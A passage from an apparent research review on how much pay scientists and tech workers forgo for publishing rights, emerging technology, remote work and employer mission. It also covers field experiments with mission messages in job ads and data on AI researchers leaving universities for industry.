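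The two sets of results can be reconciled. Stern surveyed biologists at top institutions, and PhD candidates at top institutions put a higher price on publishing, as did those who thought themselves highly able. A firm that wants only the strongest researchers will therefore find it expensive to forbid publishing, even if many other researchers wouldn't mind.

Sauermann and Roach found, however, that the strongest researchers expected higher pay whether or not an employer allowed publication. The following invented reservation wages show how both findings can hold.

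| | Firm allows publishing | Firm forbids publishing | Price of publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average scientist | $95,000 | $98,000 | $3,000 |
| Very able scientist | $115,000 | $130,000 | $15,000 |

The able scientist would accept $15,000 a year less in pay to be able to publish, and would still earn $20,000 more than the average scientist. A research laboratory can therefore pay more than most employers even though many of its staff have turned down better-paid work.

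Sauermann and Roach also found that candidates who cared about recognition from their peers or wanted to contribute to society put a higher price on the freedom to publish, while those who cared more about money put a lower price on it. Few findings link a wish to do good to a sum of money as this one does, though the sum is for the freedom to publish rather than for an employer's mission.

A scientist's reason for wanting to publish also affects what happens after hiring. Sauermann and Roach argue that a scientist who wants to advance knowledge may accept lower pay for as long as the job allows publishing, while one who wants to build a reputation may soon ask for a raise or leave for a better-paid job.

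### New technology and future pay

Software engineers can raise their market value in a similar way by learning new technology at work. In *Paying to Program?*, Tambe, Ye and Cappelli (2019) examined whether engineers accept lower pay for this opportunity, using 2007 data from a large American job board on 50,628 employed information technology (IT) workers.

Each worker reported a current wage and a target wage for the next job. Employers could see the target, so workers risked losing offers if they asked for too much and being underpaid if they asked for too little. On average, the workers earned about $73,900 and asked for about $77,800, or 5 percent more.

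Tambe and colleagues treated the target wage as something close to a reservation wage. A worker who likes the current job needs a bigger raise to leave, so the gap between the current and target wage contains information about the job's non-monetary attributes. Comparing each person's target wage with their own current wage also removes much of the ability bias, since an able worker is likely to have a high current wage and a high target.

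To find out what technology each person used, Tambe and colleagues searched the workers' CVs for programming languages and software and took the newest one used in the current job. They called a technology "emerging" if it was no more than ten years old and the number of firms using it was growing at or above the median rate for all technologies. Struts, a tool for building web applications, qualified. Python was among the old, slow-growing technologies, which shows how hard it was in 2007 to know which skills would pay off.

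They then compared the targets of people with the same current wage, education, experience and other recorded characteristics. Those who used emerging technology asked for about 2 percent more to leave. If two programmers each earn $75,000, for example, the one who doesn't use emerging technology might ask for $78,000 and the one who does might ask for about $79,600. The estimate was similar among people in the same city and among those with the same employer. It rose to 3.7 percent when they compared employers where all the sampled workers used emerging technology with employers where none did.

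The premium was about 5 percent at employers that encouraged staff to develop skills. Tambe and colleagues point out that this is $5,000 on a $100,000 salary, slightly more than the roughly $4,000 cost of a typical short programming course.

Enjoyment of new tools could explain part of this result, but workers also seem to have been thinking about future pay. The premium appeared only for technologies that were both new and spreading, where skills were scarce and increasingly in demand. If novelty alone had attracted the workers, they should also have been reluctant to leave jobs with new technologies that few firms were adopting.

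This difference was also mostly confined to people early in their careers. Workers with less than 15 years of experience asked for 2.7 percent more pay if they used emerging technology, while more experienced workers asked for only about 0.6 percent more. Among people with the same employer, the difference was 3.6 percent for the less experienced workers and roughly zero for the more experienced ones.

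This is what we would expect if the workers were investing in skills. Suppose a new skill adds $1,000 a year to a person's pay for the rest of their career. Ignoring interest, it is worth $30,000 to someone with 30 years of work left and $5,000 to someone with five. Older engineers could enjoy a new programming language just as much, but they have less time to profit from it.

People who used emerging technology also left their jobs sooner, even though they asked for more money to leave. At any given time they were about 12 percent more likely to leave than other IT workers, and 21 percent more likely in one comparison within the same firms. Engineers who simply enjoyed the work would have a reason to stay, but engineers who have gained a skill can take it to another employer, and often have to move to get its full value. The premium also tended to be larger where many other employers were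 hiring people to use the new technologies.

Reviews on Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers anonymously, fit this account. IT workers at firms with emerging technology were more likely to praise the technology and the opportunities to learn, and less likely to praise the pay. Those at firms whose technology was going out of use were more likely to praise the pay. The comparison is rough, since the reviews date from 2008 to 2014 and the wage data from 2007.

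People working with emerging technology might have asked for higher salaries to replace stock and bonuses they were giving up. Tambe and colleagues tested this on job seekers from 2011 who had also reported these other kinds of pay. The premium stayed at 2 to 3 percent after they accounted for stock, bonuses and commissions, and fell somewhat after they added health insurance and other benefits.

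A stronger objection is that a target wage depends on what other employers are likely to offer as well as on how much a person likes the current job. Someone who has just learned a scarce skill may be worth more than the current employer pays, and would then ask for a larger raise and leave sooner. The skill would still be an investment in future pay, but the extra 2 percent would measure its market value rather than what the worker had given up to learn it. Comfort with risk might also lead people both to ask for more and to choose unproven technology.

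Tambe and colleagues did not observe which jobs people took or at what pay, and everyone in their data was looking for work, so their evidence is stronger for the pattern than for the exact amount of pay people give up. The pattern is a reason to be careful with survey answers like those in the Semafor and G42 report, where a third of respondents named cutting-edge AI as a reason to consider a job. Some of them may have been thinking about how that work would help them get their next job.

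### What tech workers chose among real offers

In *Home Sweet Home*, Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia (2025) used information that Tambe and colleagues lacked: the job offers American tech workers received and which ones they chose. They collected it between May 2023 and December 2024, working with levels.fyi, a website that publishes pay at technology companies, to recruit its visitors.

The main analysis included 1,396 people with 3,351 options between them. An option could be an offer from an employer, staying in the current job or not working. The average person was 32 and had nearly seven years of experience. The average job offered $239,000 a year, of which 69 percent was salary, 24 percent equity and the rest bonus. Google, Meta and Apple were among the most common employers.

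Cullen and colleagues wanted to know how much pay these people would give up for remote work, which in their study includes jobs that are only partly remote. They assumed that each person gives every option a score and picks the highest:

score = a × ln(pay) + b (if the job is remote) + other influences

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so a 10 percent raise counts equally at any level of pay. The number a measures how strongly pay affects choices, and b does the same for remote work. The model treats the other influences as random. Cullen and colleagues found that a = 1.239 and b = 0.367 best fit people's choices.

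These two numbers give the average willingness to pay, meaning the share of pay that a worker would give up for remote work. Suppose an office job pays W and a remote job pays a fraction s less, or (1 − s)W. The worker is indifferent between them when their scores are equal:

a ln(W) = a ln((1 − s)W) + b

Since ln((1 − s)W) is the same as ln(1 − s) + ln(W), the terms in W cancel:

0 = a ln(1 − s) + b

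ln(1 − s) = −b/a

s = 1 − exp(−b/a)

The average worker would give up 25.6 percent of pay for remote work (0.367 / 1.239 = 0.296, and 1 − exp(−0.296) = 0.256). A remote job paying $178,000 would therefore be as attractive as an office job paying the average offer of $239,000, a difference of about $61,000 a year.

The 95 percent confidence interval for the value these workers placed on remote work runs from 10.5 to 40.7 percent of pay, or about $25,000 to $97,000. They therefore valued remote work highly, but the amount is very uncertain.

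Cullen and colleagues used the same method to value other features of a job. The figures below come from a version of the model that also accounts for benefits, location, whether the employer is a startup and whether the person already works there. The value of remote work is slightly higher in this version.

| Feature of the job | Share of pay given up | At $239,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote instead of in the office | 27.8% | $66,000 |
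| Employer with one more point on Glassdoor | 21.8% | $52,000 |
| State with a better quality of life (one standard deviation) | 6.3% | $15,000 |
| Publicly traded employer | 4.4% | $11,000 |

A Glassdoor rating runs from one to five stars and reflects employees' overall satisfaction with a company. In a simpler model with only pay, remote work and the rating, one extra star was worth 20.5 percent of pay. Of the features in the table, the rating comes closest to measuring how much pay engineers would give up for a good employer, but it combines everything that makes employees rate a company highly, which could include both its purpose and generous pay. The rating was missing for 19 percent of the options, mainly because small companies often have no Glassdoor page, so it is least informative about young firms.

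### Why the estimate is so high

The estimate for remote work is three to five times as high as in earlier studies, most of which put it at 5 to 10 percent of pay. Tech workers may value remote work more than other people do. In a separate survey that Cullen and colleagues examined, which asked about a hypothetical pay cut, the average worker said they would accept 7 percent, and IT workers earning over $150,000 said they would accept 15.8 percent.

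They attribute much of the remaining gap to how earlier researchers asked the question. Workers may understate in surveys how much they value remote work because they worry that employers will use their answers to justify large pay cuts. People probably overstate how much they value mission.

Part of the gap could also come from the model. By its estimates, a worker choosing between two jobs that differ only in whether they are remote would pick the remote one 59 percent of the time, a fairly modest preference. But the worker would pick a job paying twice as much as a similar one only 70 percent of the time. The 25.6 percent estimate is high partly because pay seems to have had so little influence on people's decisions.

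The model may have underestimated how much pay influenced people's choices. If the best-paid jobs came with long hours that the data did not record, some people would have turned them down because of the hours, making it look as if they cared little about money. If the true effect of pay were twice as large and the effect of remote work were unchanged, the formula would put the value of remote work at 13.8 percent, close to what well-paid IT workers said in the survey. Cullen and colleagues tested many other explanations by adding information about employers and places, which left the value of remote work about the same or slightly higher, but they could not rule out that features they had not measured affected the result.

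Some of the choices in the data were also predictions, although the stakes were real. If people had not yet accepted an offer, Cullen and colleagues used the one they thought they would most likely accept.

People with at least six years of experience gave up an estimated 41 percent of pay for remote work, compared with 16 percent for those with less experience. The difference was not statistically significant, so it might be chance. If it is real, one reason may be that junior engineers want to learn from colleagues in person or fear that remote work will slow their promotion.

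The published version of the study does not settle how precise the estimate is, because it is unclear whether the estimate rests on more choices than before. The abstract by Cullen and colleagues describes job offers and choices from more than 3,000 employees and again reports a willingness to pay of 25 percent. But UCLA Anderson Review's *Tech Workers Take Much Lower Pay to Ditch the Office*, a summary of the published article, gives a sample of 1,396 workers and an estimate of 25.6 percent. The larger sample may include people whom the researchers left out of the main analysis because they had only one option or had accepted none.

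### Remote jobs did not pay less

Cullen and colleagues found that remote tech workers earned 1.1 percent more on average than office workers with the same company, job title, location and level of experience. One might expect employers to offer remote workers less, a compensating differential, if tech workers would give up a quarter of their pay for remote work. The comparison used salaries that people had reported to levels.fyi between June 2023 and June 2024. It covered 4,352 groups of matched workers, each with at least one remote and one office worker.

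The salaries alone would suggest that engineers don't care where they work, whereas their choices among offers suggest that they care a great deal.

Cullen and colleagues suggest that companies may not yet have learned to set pay for remote work, which became common only recently. Companies may also offer both remote work and higher pay to the people they most want to hire. Rules or norms about equal pay seem a less likely explanation, because people in the same group often earned very different amounts for other reasons.

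Sorting is another possible explanation. About 82 percent of the options in the study were at least partly remote, so the marginal worker may have been unwilling to accept any pay cut for remote work.

The salary comparison also can't show whether companies with mostly remote staff pay less than companies that require everyone to come in, because it compares remote and office workers at the same company. People who compare offers from different employers would be choosing between those two kinds of company.

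### No comparable price for an AI company's mission

These estimates make it hard to argue that highly paid engineers care only about money, but they don't measure how much anyone would give up for a mission. Remote work offers a shorter commute and a more flexible day, and a person can value it at $61,000 a year without caring about the employer's purpose. The estimates are mainly useful for comparison. If a future study found that engineers would give up 5 percent of pay for a mission, that would be a real sacrifice, but much smaller than what they seem willing to give up to work from home.

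No published study appears to use real job offers to estimate how much pay engineers would give up for an AI company's mission. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), among the closest recent work, computer science students in Canada and the United States ranked pay and ethical concerns alongside location, work-life balance, workplace culture and professional development. Like the Stack Overflow ranking, theirs doesn't show how much pay a student would give up for an employer with better ethics. ESMT Berlin (2023) reports that high-ability graduates earn roughly 20 percent less in startups, but this doesn't show it either, since startups differ from established firms in much more than purpose.

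The method that Cullen and colleagues used could in principle estimate the appeal of a particular company. One version of their model has a separate term for each of the 48 most common employers, which measures how much more or less often people chose that employer than its pay and other recorded features would predict. Dividing this term by the effect of pay would show how much pay people would give up to work there, or how much extra they would require. For an AI company, that amount would reflect the mission together with the company's other unrecorded attributes.

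Equity is a further problem because the recorded value of an offer can differ greatly from what the candidate expects to receive. Suppose an engineer chooses between two jobs she finds equally interesting. An AI company offers $200,000 in salary and $200,000 a year in shares, and a large technology company offers $500,000, nearly all of it in cash. If she takes the first offer, she will appear in the data to have given up $100,000 a year, or 20 percent of the larger offer, and a researcher might attribute this to the mission.

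But if she expects the shares to triple, she thinks the first offer is worth $800,000, so she has chosen the offer she expects to pay more. Someone who took the same offer expecting the shares to become worthless would be giving up $300,000 for the mission. Their choices would look identical in the data. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask candidates at the time of the offer what they expected the shares to be worth.

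It would also need employers that differ in mission but offer similar work, colleagues and prospects. Such employers are hard to find among the few companies that train the most advanced models. Economists have taken an easier approach in field experiments, keeping the job and the pay the same and changing only what applicants hear about the job's purpose.

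## Experiments that test whether a mission message attracts workers

In these field experiments, researchers randomly show some people a job description with a statement of purpose and others the same description without it. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in ability, wealth and idealism, even though nobody has measured these traits. If those who see the statement apply more often or ask for less pay, the statement is the likely reason.

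For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List founded a data-entry firm to run such an experiment. They advertised short-term work on the classified-ads website Craigslist in 12 American cities. Everyone saw the same brief advertisement, and 1,103 people asked for details. The researchers replied with an email offering either $11 or $15 an hour. About half of the emails also explained in four sentences that some of the firm's clients were charities, which it served at cost.

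| Share who applied | Neutral email | Email with social purpose |
|---|---|---|
| $11 an hour | 30.1% | 38.2% |
| $15 an hour | 40.8% | 49.4% |

On average, the four sentences raised the share who applied by 8.4 percentage points, and the extra $4 an hour raised it by 11 points. If applications rise steadily with pay, the sentences were worth about $3 an hour to the firm as a recruiting tool. That figure is rough because, given the uncertainty Hedblom and colleagues report for each group's application rate, the true effect of the sentences could be anywhere from about 3 to 14 points.

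The sentences worked about as well at $15 as at $11, so higher pay did not make the purpose less attractive. But applying for a job takes little effort, and an applicant has not yet given up any pay.

### Lower pay demands

Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, measured how much pay people would give up. Her first experiment used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for tasks that take a few minutes. Posing as a fictitious company, she offered 434 American workers a one-minute job interpreting an image. Most first read about the company's donations to charity, but a comparison group of 92 did not.

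Each worker then marked which payments between 0 and 30 cents they would accept. The company drew a payment at random, and only people who had said they would accept that amount could do the job. This gave workers a reason to be honest, because asking for more could not raise the payment but could lose them the job. For example, someone willing to work for 12 cents who claimed to need 20 would lose the job if the draw was 15.

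Workers who had read about the donations asked for an average of 14.0 cents, compared with 15.8 cents in the comparison group. The 11 percent difference was only marginally significant, so it might be due to chance.

The effect was much larger among workers whose previous employers had approved all their work. Without the message, they asked for 6.9 cents more than other workers, and the message removed 6.1 cents of that premium. This resembles the finding in the previous section that very able scientists put a higher price on publishing. But only about two dozen people in the comparison group had perfect records.

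For her second experiment, Burbano worked with a real startup that advertised two data-entry jobs on Elance, a marketplace for larger freelance projects. Of the 79 applicants, about half read that the company wanted to have a positive impact on the community and the environment. Their bids averaged $73.10, 44 percent below the others' average of $130.59.

A few very high bids in the comparison group account for part of that gap. When Burbano excluded the highest and lowest 2 percent of bids and adjusted for differences between the applicants, the message lowered bids by about $33. The message also promised customers excellent service, and she could not separate the effect of that promise from that of the social aims. The experiment is reasonable evidence that such a message can lower pay demands, but 44 percent is not a reliable estimate of the size of the effect.

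### What workers infer from the message

A company that gives part of its profit to charity doesn't necessarily have a mission in the strict sense, because its work may serve no social purpose. Workers may also value the donations as a sign that the employer is honest. On Mechanical Turk, a worker has to trust a stranger to pay, and a generous company may seem less likely to cheat.

Burbano asked the workers who had read about the donations how they interpreted them. Those who took the donations as a sign that the company would treat workers well asked for 3.9 cents less than the rest. When she analyzed several reactions together, workers who said the donations made them feel good, or who saw the job as a way to give to charity, did not ask for significantly less. These are correlations, but they suggest that even a selfish worker could have accepted lower pay after reading the message.

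Random assignment can show that a mission message changed people's behaviour without showing which of their beliefs it changed. People might accept lower pay because the message made them trust the employer, rather than because they were willing to make a sacrifice for its cause.

### Messages that put people off

A social message can also repel people. For *What Motivates Innovative Entrepreneurs?* (2020), Guzman, Oh and Sen worked with the MIT Inclusive Innovation Challenge, a contest for startups that use technology to widen economic opportunity. In three experiments, they invited more than 14,000 people, most of them founders or other entrepreneurs, to learn about the contest or enter it. One version of the invitation emphasised making a difference in the world, another emphasised prize money, and a neutral version emphasised technology.

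For places with altruism near the bottom and top of the range, the table shows how people responded to the money message compared with the social message. Guzman and colleagues measured altruism with survey data on the country or American state where each person lived.

| Participants and outcome | Men | Women | Less altruistic places | More altruistic places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,511 email recipients: clicks | +54.5% | −31.4% | +67.0% | −59.8% |
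| 1,196 readers of a startup newsletter: time on website | no data | no data | +244 seconds | −309 seconds |
| 802 chief executives who had registered: odds of applying | +96.5% | −24.3% | +33.7% | −47.3% |

The last row gives odds, which are easy to mistake for probabilities. If 30 percent of men would have applied after the social message, a 96.5 percent increase in the odds means that about 46 percent would have applied after the money message.

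Men's odds of applying were also 85 percent higher after the neutral message than after the social one. Mentioning prize money therefore added little, and the social message seems to have discouraged men. Women clicked on the money and neutral messages about equally often, but clicked on the social message more often.

The experiments' results are impressively consistent, especially since a full application took at least two hours. But nobody had to give up pay to enter the contest, and founders' motives may differ from those of employees. Many of the email recipients had also signed up for news of a contest with an openly social aim, so they would have known its purpose even if they received the neutral message.

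Similar divisions appear among job seekers in Brazil. In *Polarizing Corporations*, Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues worked with the country's largest job platform to study preferences for employers' environmental, social and governance (ESG) practices. Participants rated invented job postings and, Colonnelli explains, had an incentive to answer honestly because they would then receive real postings that matched their preferences. On average they preferred employers with ESG practices, and the preference was strongest among highly educated, white and politically liberal people. A follow-up, *ESG Is The Most Polarizing Nonwage Amenity*, reports that other non-monetary attributes divided these groups very little, except that women had a stronger preference for working from home.

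Whom a product is meant to help can also affect whether people apply. In early results from a hiring experiment, Delecourt, Koning and Chopra (*When do ideas attract talent*) found that candidates were 15 percentage points less likely to apply to a startup when its idea focused on women than when it did not.

An average effect near zero could therefore result from strong reactions in opposite directions. An employer might even welcome a message that puts off people who don't share its aims, since the remaining applicants would be more committed. Whether losing the others is worthwhile depends on how many jobs the employer has to fill and how able those people are.

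### Advertisements for engineers and programmers

*How to Attract Talent?* (Fuchs, Heinz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on workers much closer to the engineers whom AI companies hire. For a year from October 2022, the researchers varied every new advertisement for science, engineering and computing jobs at a German unit of a large semiconductor company. Each of the 105 advertisements ran for ten days with a line about career and salary growth, ten days with a line about flexibility and ten days with neither, in random order. The company received 1,583 applications.

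For entry-level jobs, the line about growth raised applications by about 35 percent, or roughly four extra applications per job over 30 days, and the line about flexibility raised them by about 44 percent, or roughly five. The growth line attracted more men but no more women, while the flexibility line attracted more of both. The growth line, which appealed to money and advancement, did not lower the quality of the applicants. It brought in more graduates of highly ranked universities, more people whom managers considered a good fit and more whom the company invited to interview.

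Neither line had a detectable effect on applications for jobs that required experience. Fuchs and colleagues had predicted a smaller effect for these jobs, because experienced workers already know more about the industry and its employers. Both attributes appeared in the long list of benefits at the bottom of every advertisement, so the added lines only made them more prominent.

The researchers showed that one sentence can change who applies for an engineering job. They did not test a sentence about the company's mission, though its chips go into electric cars, wind turbines and solar panels.

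They also surveyed 2,000 students in technical subjects and found that the line about growth made students expect less flexibility. A line about mission could have similar side effects, such as making readers expect long hours.

Experiments with startups have varied information about the firm's quality instead of its purpose. Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues found in *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors' Reputation?* that job seekers were more interested in a startup when they learned that a leading investor had backed it. Learning that it had recently raised money made no difference.

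Bryan, Hoffman and Sariri (2022) built a job board for 26 science-based startups and showed some business-school graduates expert ratings of the firms' science or business models. The ratings moved applications towards the higher-rated firms, partly by changing beliefs about the firms' chances of exceptional success. Strong science can therefore attract people who hope for valuable shares as well as people who love science.

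For programming itself, enjoyment seems to matter more than encouragement. Buchanan (2021), in *Willingness to Be Paid*, offered 310 students at an American public university an hour of paid programming after an hour of training. Almost none were studying computer science. Each student stated the lowest pay they would accept for the programming, from $15 to $85, and a random draw then set the offer. The average minimum students stated was about $25.

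Students who did not enjoy programming, or did not expect to, asked for about $9 more than the others. They might have been busier, so Buchanan also asked how much they would need for an equally long and tedious counting task. Disliking programming still added about $3 to the extra pay a student wanted for programming instead of counting, a small compensating differential for unpleasant work.

Buchanan did not randomly assign enjoyment, and students reported it only after stating their pay. Confident students may have expected both to enjoy the task and to pass the quiz required to earn most of the money. The study did not test a mission message, since none of the students heard that the work served a social purpose.

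Buchanan randomly assigned a message telling students without programming experience not to worry because they could do it. It had no significant effect on the pay they asked for. In a follow-up with higher stakes, a message that other beginners had succeeded lowered students' confidence and raised their pay demands, which suggests that an employer trying to inspire people can sound patronising.

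### Do people recruited by purpose work better or stay longer?

A purpose could improve a firm's output by attracting better workers or by making the same workers try harder. Hedblom and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the two effects. They hired 170 of their applicants for ten days to record details such as potholes and broken windows from photographs of city streets. Every other day, each worker saw a note saying that the day's client was a non-profit helping underprivileged children get a better education. On the remaining days, the client was an ordinary company. Workers saw these notes regardless of which email had recruited them.

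According to the researchers' statistical model, people recruited with the social message spent about 15 percent less time on each photograph than other recruits and were about 4 percent more accurate. The notes had a separate effect. On days with a non-profit client, the same person spent 24 percent less time on each photograph and 42 percent less time idle between photographs, while accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point.

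The higher wage also attracted better workers. People recruited at $15 an hour were about 13 percent more accurate than those recruited at $11, a larger difference than the appeal to purpose made. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the study compared only 170 people, whose average time per photograph ranged from 17 seconds to more than seven minutes.

Other experiments have found both benefits and harms. Burbano (2019), in *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good*, found that a message about charitable giving made online workers more willing to do extra work, especially those who cared most about helping others. But Hedblom and colleagues report that List and Momeni (2017), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, found that such a message led some employees to misbehave more at work.

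There is much less evidence on whether workers attracted by a mission message stay. Hedblom and colleagues could not measure long-term retention because the job lasted only ten days, and Burbano's 2016 experiments ended before or soon after the work began.

Delfino examined retention in an experiment in Britain's national recruitment programme for social workers, but her messages described how effective past workers had been, not the purpose of the job. Learning that past workers had not been very effective encouraged men to apply and helped the employer hire and retain more talented men. This shows that recruitment messages can have lasting effects, but not that people who come for a mission stay longer.

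### From small jobs to AI companies

Social messages changed real applications and pay demands in these experiments, so it is difficult to argue that people only claim to value mission in surveys. But most of the subjects were doing brief, low-paid work, and the percentages may not apply to an engineer's salary. The message on Mechanical Turk lowered pay demands by 11 percent, which was less than 2 cents. Eleven percent of the average offer in Cullen and colleagues' study of tech workers would be about $26,000 a year.

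Well-known AI companies also have less to gain from stating their mission in a job advertisement. Experienced researchers probably know the mission already, just as experienced engineers may already have known what the semiconductor company offered. If an AI company added its mission to half of its advertisements and applications did not change, the mission might still be the main reason people apply.

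Burbano's workers knew almost nothing about the employer beyond a few sentences. Someone considering an AI company can talk to its staff and look at its record, and after joining can see whether it acts on its stated purpose. An experiment with a message can't show how people respond when an employer does or doesn't do so over several years.

In AI, a mission statement may also lead applicants to expect more from the company's shares. An experiment could test this by varying the statement and then asking candidates what they expected of the shares, their colleagues and the working hours, much as Fuchs and colleagues did with their students. If the statement made candidates accept lower pay without improving any of those expectations, that would be much stronger evidence that they wanted to serve the mission.

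## Why AI researchers leave universities for companies

Since 2001, a growing share of AI researchers in the United States have worked for companies, which pay the best of them several times what universities do. The higher pay could explain why they left, but so could the computing power, data and products that companies were acquiring and universities could not match. Unlike experiments with one-minute jobs, employment records show what researchers earned before and after they moved, but not why they moved.

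### Linking papers to payrolls

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021 by linking a database of academic publications to employment records held by the US Census Bureau. The publication database lists authors' names and institutions, but it has no earnings data and does not cover people after they stop publishing. The Census Bureau records add each worker's employer and quarterly earnings.

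They made the link in three steps. They first searched for people with the author's name within 50 miles of the author's institution, which often produced several candidates. They then found the institution in the Census Bureau's register of businesses. Finally, they looked for a candidate who had worked there within two years of the paper's publication. If three people called Maria Garcia lived near a university, only the one on its payroll at the right time would count as the author. The method matched 63 percent of paper-author pairs. It tended to miss people who lived far from the institution they listed.

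Akcigit and colleagues counted people as AI researchers if they had published more papers in AI or a related field than in any other. The related fields were machine learning, computer vision, pattern recognition, natural language processing, mathematical optimisation and data science. "Industry" meant any employer outside higher education, so a data scientist who left a university for a hospital would count as moving to industry. The group can include people who wrote a paper or two as students and then stopped doing research.

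### A wider pay gap and more departures

The share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. The number of matched AI researchers grew in both sectors over the period, from 3,500 to 22,500 in industry and from 3,800 to 12,000 in academia.

Pay rose much faster in industry, especially at the top. The table gives the annual earnings, in 2015 dollars, that put a researcher in the top 1 or 10 percent of each sector.

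| | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry, top 1 percent | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Academia, top 1 percent | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Industry, top 10 percent | $236,300 | $517,300 |
| Academia, top 10 percent | $183,500 | $185,700 |

The industry figures include vested shares and exercised options, but not unexercised options or later gains in the share price, so they probably understate what the best-paid people received.

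The share of academic AI researchers leaving for industry each year also rose, from about 2.2 percent around 2010 to 3.4 percent in 2021. Among those under 40, it rose from 4.4 to 6.6 percent, while among older researchers it stayed at about 1 percent. If nobody returned, 36 percent of a group of young academics would have left after ten years at the 4.4 percent rate, and about half at the 6.6 percent rate. In practice, about 70 percent of those who left were still in industry five years later.

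After 2017, young researchers moved more often to firms that had at least 1,000 employees and were at least 20 years old. The annual rate rose from 2.6 to 3.8 percent, while the rate for all other firms stayed at 2.6 percent. Part of this increase may come from how firms were classified. Google, founded in 1998, would have joined the older group in 2018 if the records date it from its founding, and Meta, founded in 2004, would have counted as a young firm throughout. But reclassifying Google would not change the combined rate, which also rose.

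### What leavers gained

The top earners in industry and academia are different people, so the gap in their pay doesn't show how much anyone gained by moving. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, has the same problem when it compares average pay of $113,000 for computer science professors with $335,000 for research scientists at companies such as Meta.

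Akcigit and colleagues followed people who changed jobs between 2004 and 2018. They compared academics who left for industry with academics of the same age and field who moved to another academic employer in the same year. This comparison accounts for the raise that people tend to get wherever they move.

Three years after the move, the earnings of those who left had risen by 63 percent relative to the comparison group. The equivalent figure for scientists in all fields was 23 percent. The AI researchers who left also published about 65 percent fewer papers a year, relative to the comparison group. Their patents rose by 530 percent, from a low average of 0.06 a year to roughly one every two and a half years.

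The 63 percent is the rise in leavers' pay relative to that of academics who changed universities, not the gap in pay after the move. Before moving, the leavers earned about 37 percent less than the other group and published less, at 2.1 papers a year compared with 3.4. Starting from 63 percent of the other group's pay, a relative rise of 63 percent brings them to about 103 percent (0.63 × 1.63 = 1.03), so the raise was about enough to catch up. This calculation is rough because the starting averages, unlike the main comparison, don't adjust for age and field.

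Many of the leavers were probably postdoctoral researchers or others early in their careers, for whom any permanent job would have brought a large raise. Few can have been star professors going from $400,000 to $2 million. The comparison also includes only people who stayed in industry for at least four years, so it leaves out those who were disappointed and soon returned to a university. This may make the gains from moving look larger than a typical researcher could have expected.

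### Whether pay caused the moves

Pay and departures rose over the same period, and both seem to have followed technical breakthroughs. Top salaries began to rise sharply around 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Researchers moved to large, old firms at a faster rate after 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Both systems worked much better with large amounts of data and computing power. Companies therefore had more reason to pay for researchers, who also had more use for the companies' data and computers. The timing can't show whether pay or these resources drew researchers away.

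Better equipment may partly explain why companies pay more. *Industry or Academia, Basic or Applied?* (Agarwal and Ohyama, 2012) models the scientific job market as a matching problem, in which scientists differ in ability and in how much they value non-monetary rewards, while employers differ in the equipment they provide and in how closely basic and applied scientists work together. In the model, equipment adds more to the output of abler scientists, so the best-equipped employers can outbid others for them.

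Suppose a good AI researcher produces work worth $200,000 a year with a university's computers and $600,000 with a company's, while an exceptional one produces $1 million and $3 million. The company can offer the first researcher up to $400,000 more than the university could, and the second up to $2 million more. The gap between company and university pay would then widen most for the top researchers, as happened in AI, even if neither researcher cared more about money than before. Anyone who accepts the company's offer also gets both its computers and the higher salary.

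Agarwal and Ohyama tested their model on National Science Foundation data from 1995 to 2006. As the model predicted, scientists with a stronger preference for non-monetary rewards were more likely to choose academia. But differences in ability and equipment also affected pay, so this preference could not explain the whole pay gap between industry and academia. Academics in basic research started on lower pay than their industry counterparts but caught up later in life, so starting salaries overstate how much they gave up over a career.

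In 2003, universities spent about $140,000 on research per basic scientist, compared with $60,000 in industry. A basic scientist who took a company job for the money often had to accept less support for research, so the choice was a reasonable test of how much they cared about pay. Universities have since lost this advantage in much of AI. A researcher who wants to train large models no longer faces that trade-off, because the better-paid job now tends to have better equipment too.

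Young researchers left most often, but that doesn't identify a motive either. They have more years in which to benefit from higher pay, but they are also less likely to have tenure and may have no permanent academic job to stay in. CSET's *AI Faculty Shortages* similarly argues that universities created too few faculty posts for the people who might have filled them. In the records, a researcher who joined a company for lack of a faculty post would look the same as one whom the company had lured away.

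### How much computing power matters to researchers

Records can't separate these motives, so the best available evidence comes from asking researchers. In 2022, CSET surveyed AI researchers in the United States about the resources they needed (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024, *Resource Democratization*). CSET collected about 31,000 email addresses, mostly of people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and received 410 complete responses, 274 of them from academics.

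According to Gilbert + Tobin's *The AI innovation race*, a law firm's summary of CSET's survey results, 70 percent of academics named better pay as a significant reason to move to industry, and 35 percent named better computing resources. CSET's own summary confirms that most academics did not regard computing as a major reason to leave. This is the most direct evidence that pay matters more than computing resources. The survey answers probably understate the difference, since people tend to report motives that reflect well on them, and wanting better computers sounds more admirable than wanting a higher salary.

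Other answers in the survey also suggest that computing power was not most researchers' main concern. Ninety percent called specialised knowledge or talent very or extremely important to their most significant project, compared with 52 percent for large amounts of computing. If their budget doubled, about half would hire people first, and only about a fifth would buy computing first. Academics reported spending less money on computing than industry researchers but using a similar number of hours on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models. But an hour on an old chip counted the same as an hour on a new one, so academics may still have had much less computing power.

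A more serious limitation of the survey as evidence of why people leave is that the academics in it had not left. Those unwilling to work without a company's computers may already have moved to industry. In an AIhub interview, *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), two of the survey's researchers suggested that academics with little computing power had settled into topics that needed little of it. That fits the finding in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) that purely academic teams had become less common in research that needs a lot of computing, especially on the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

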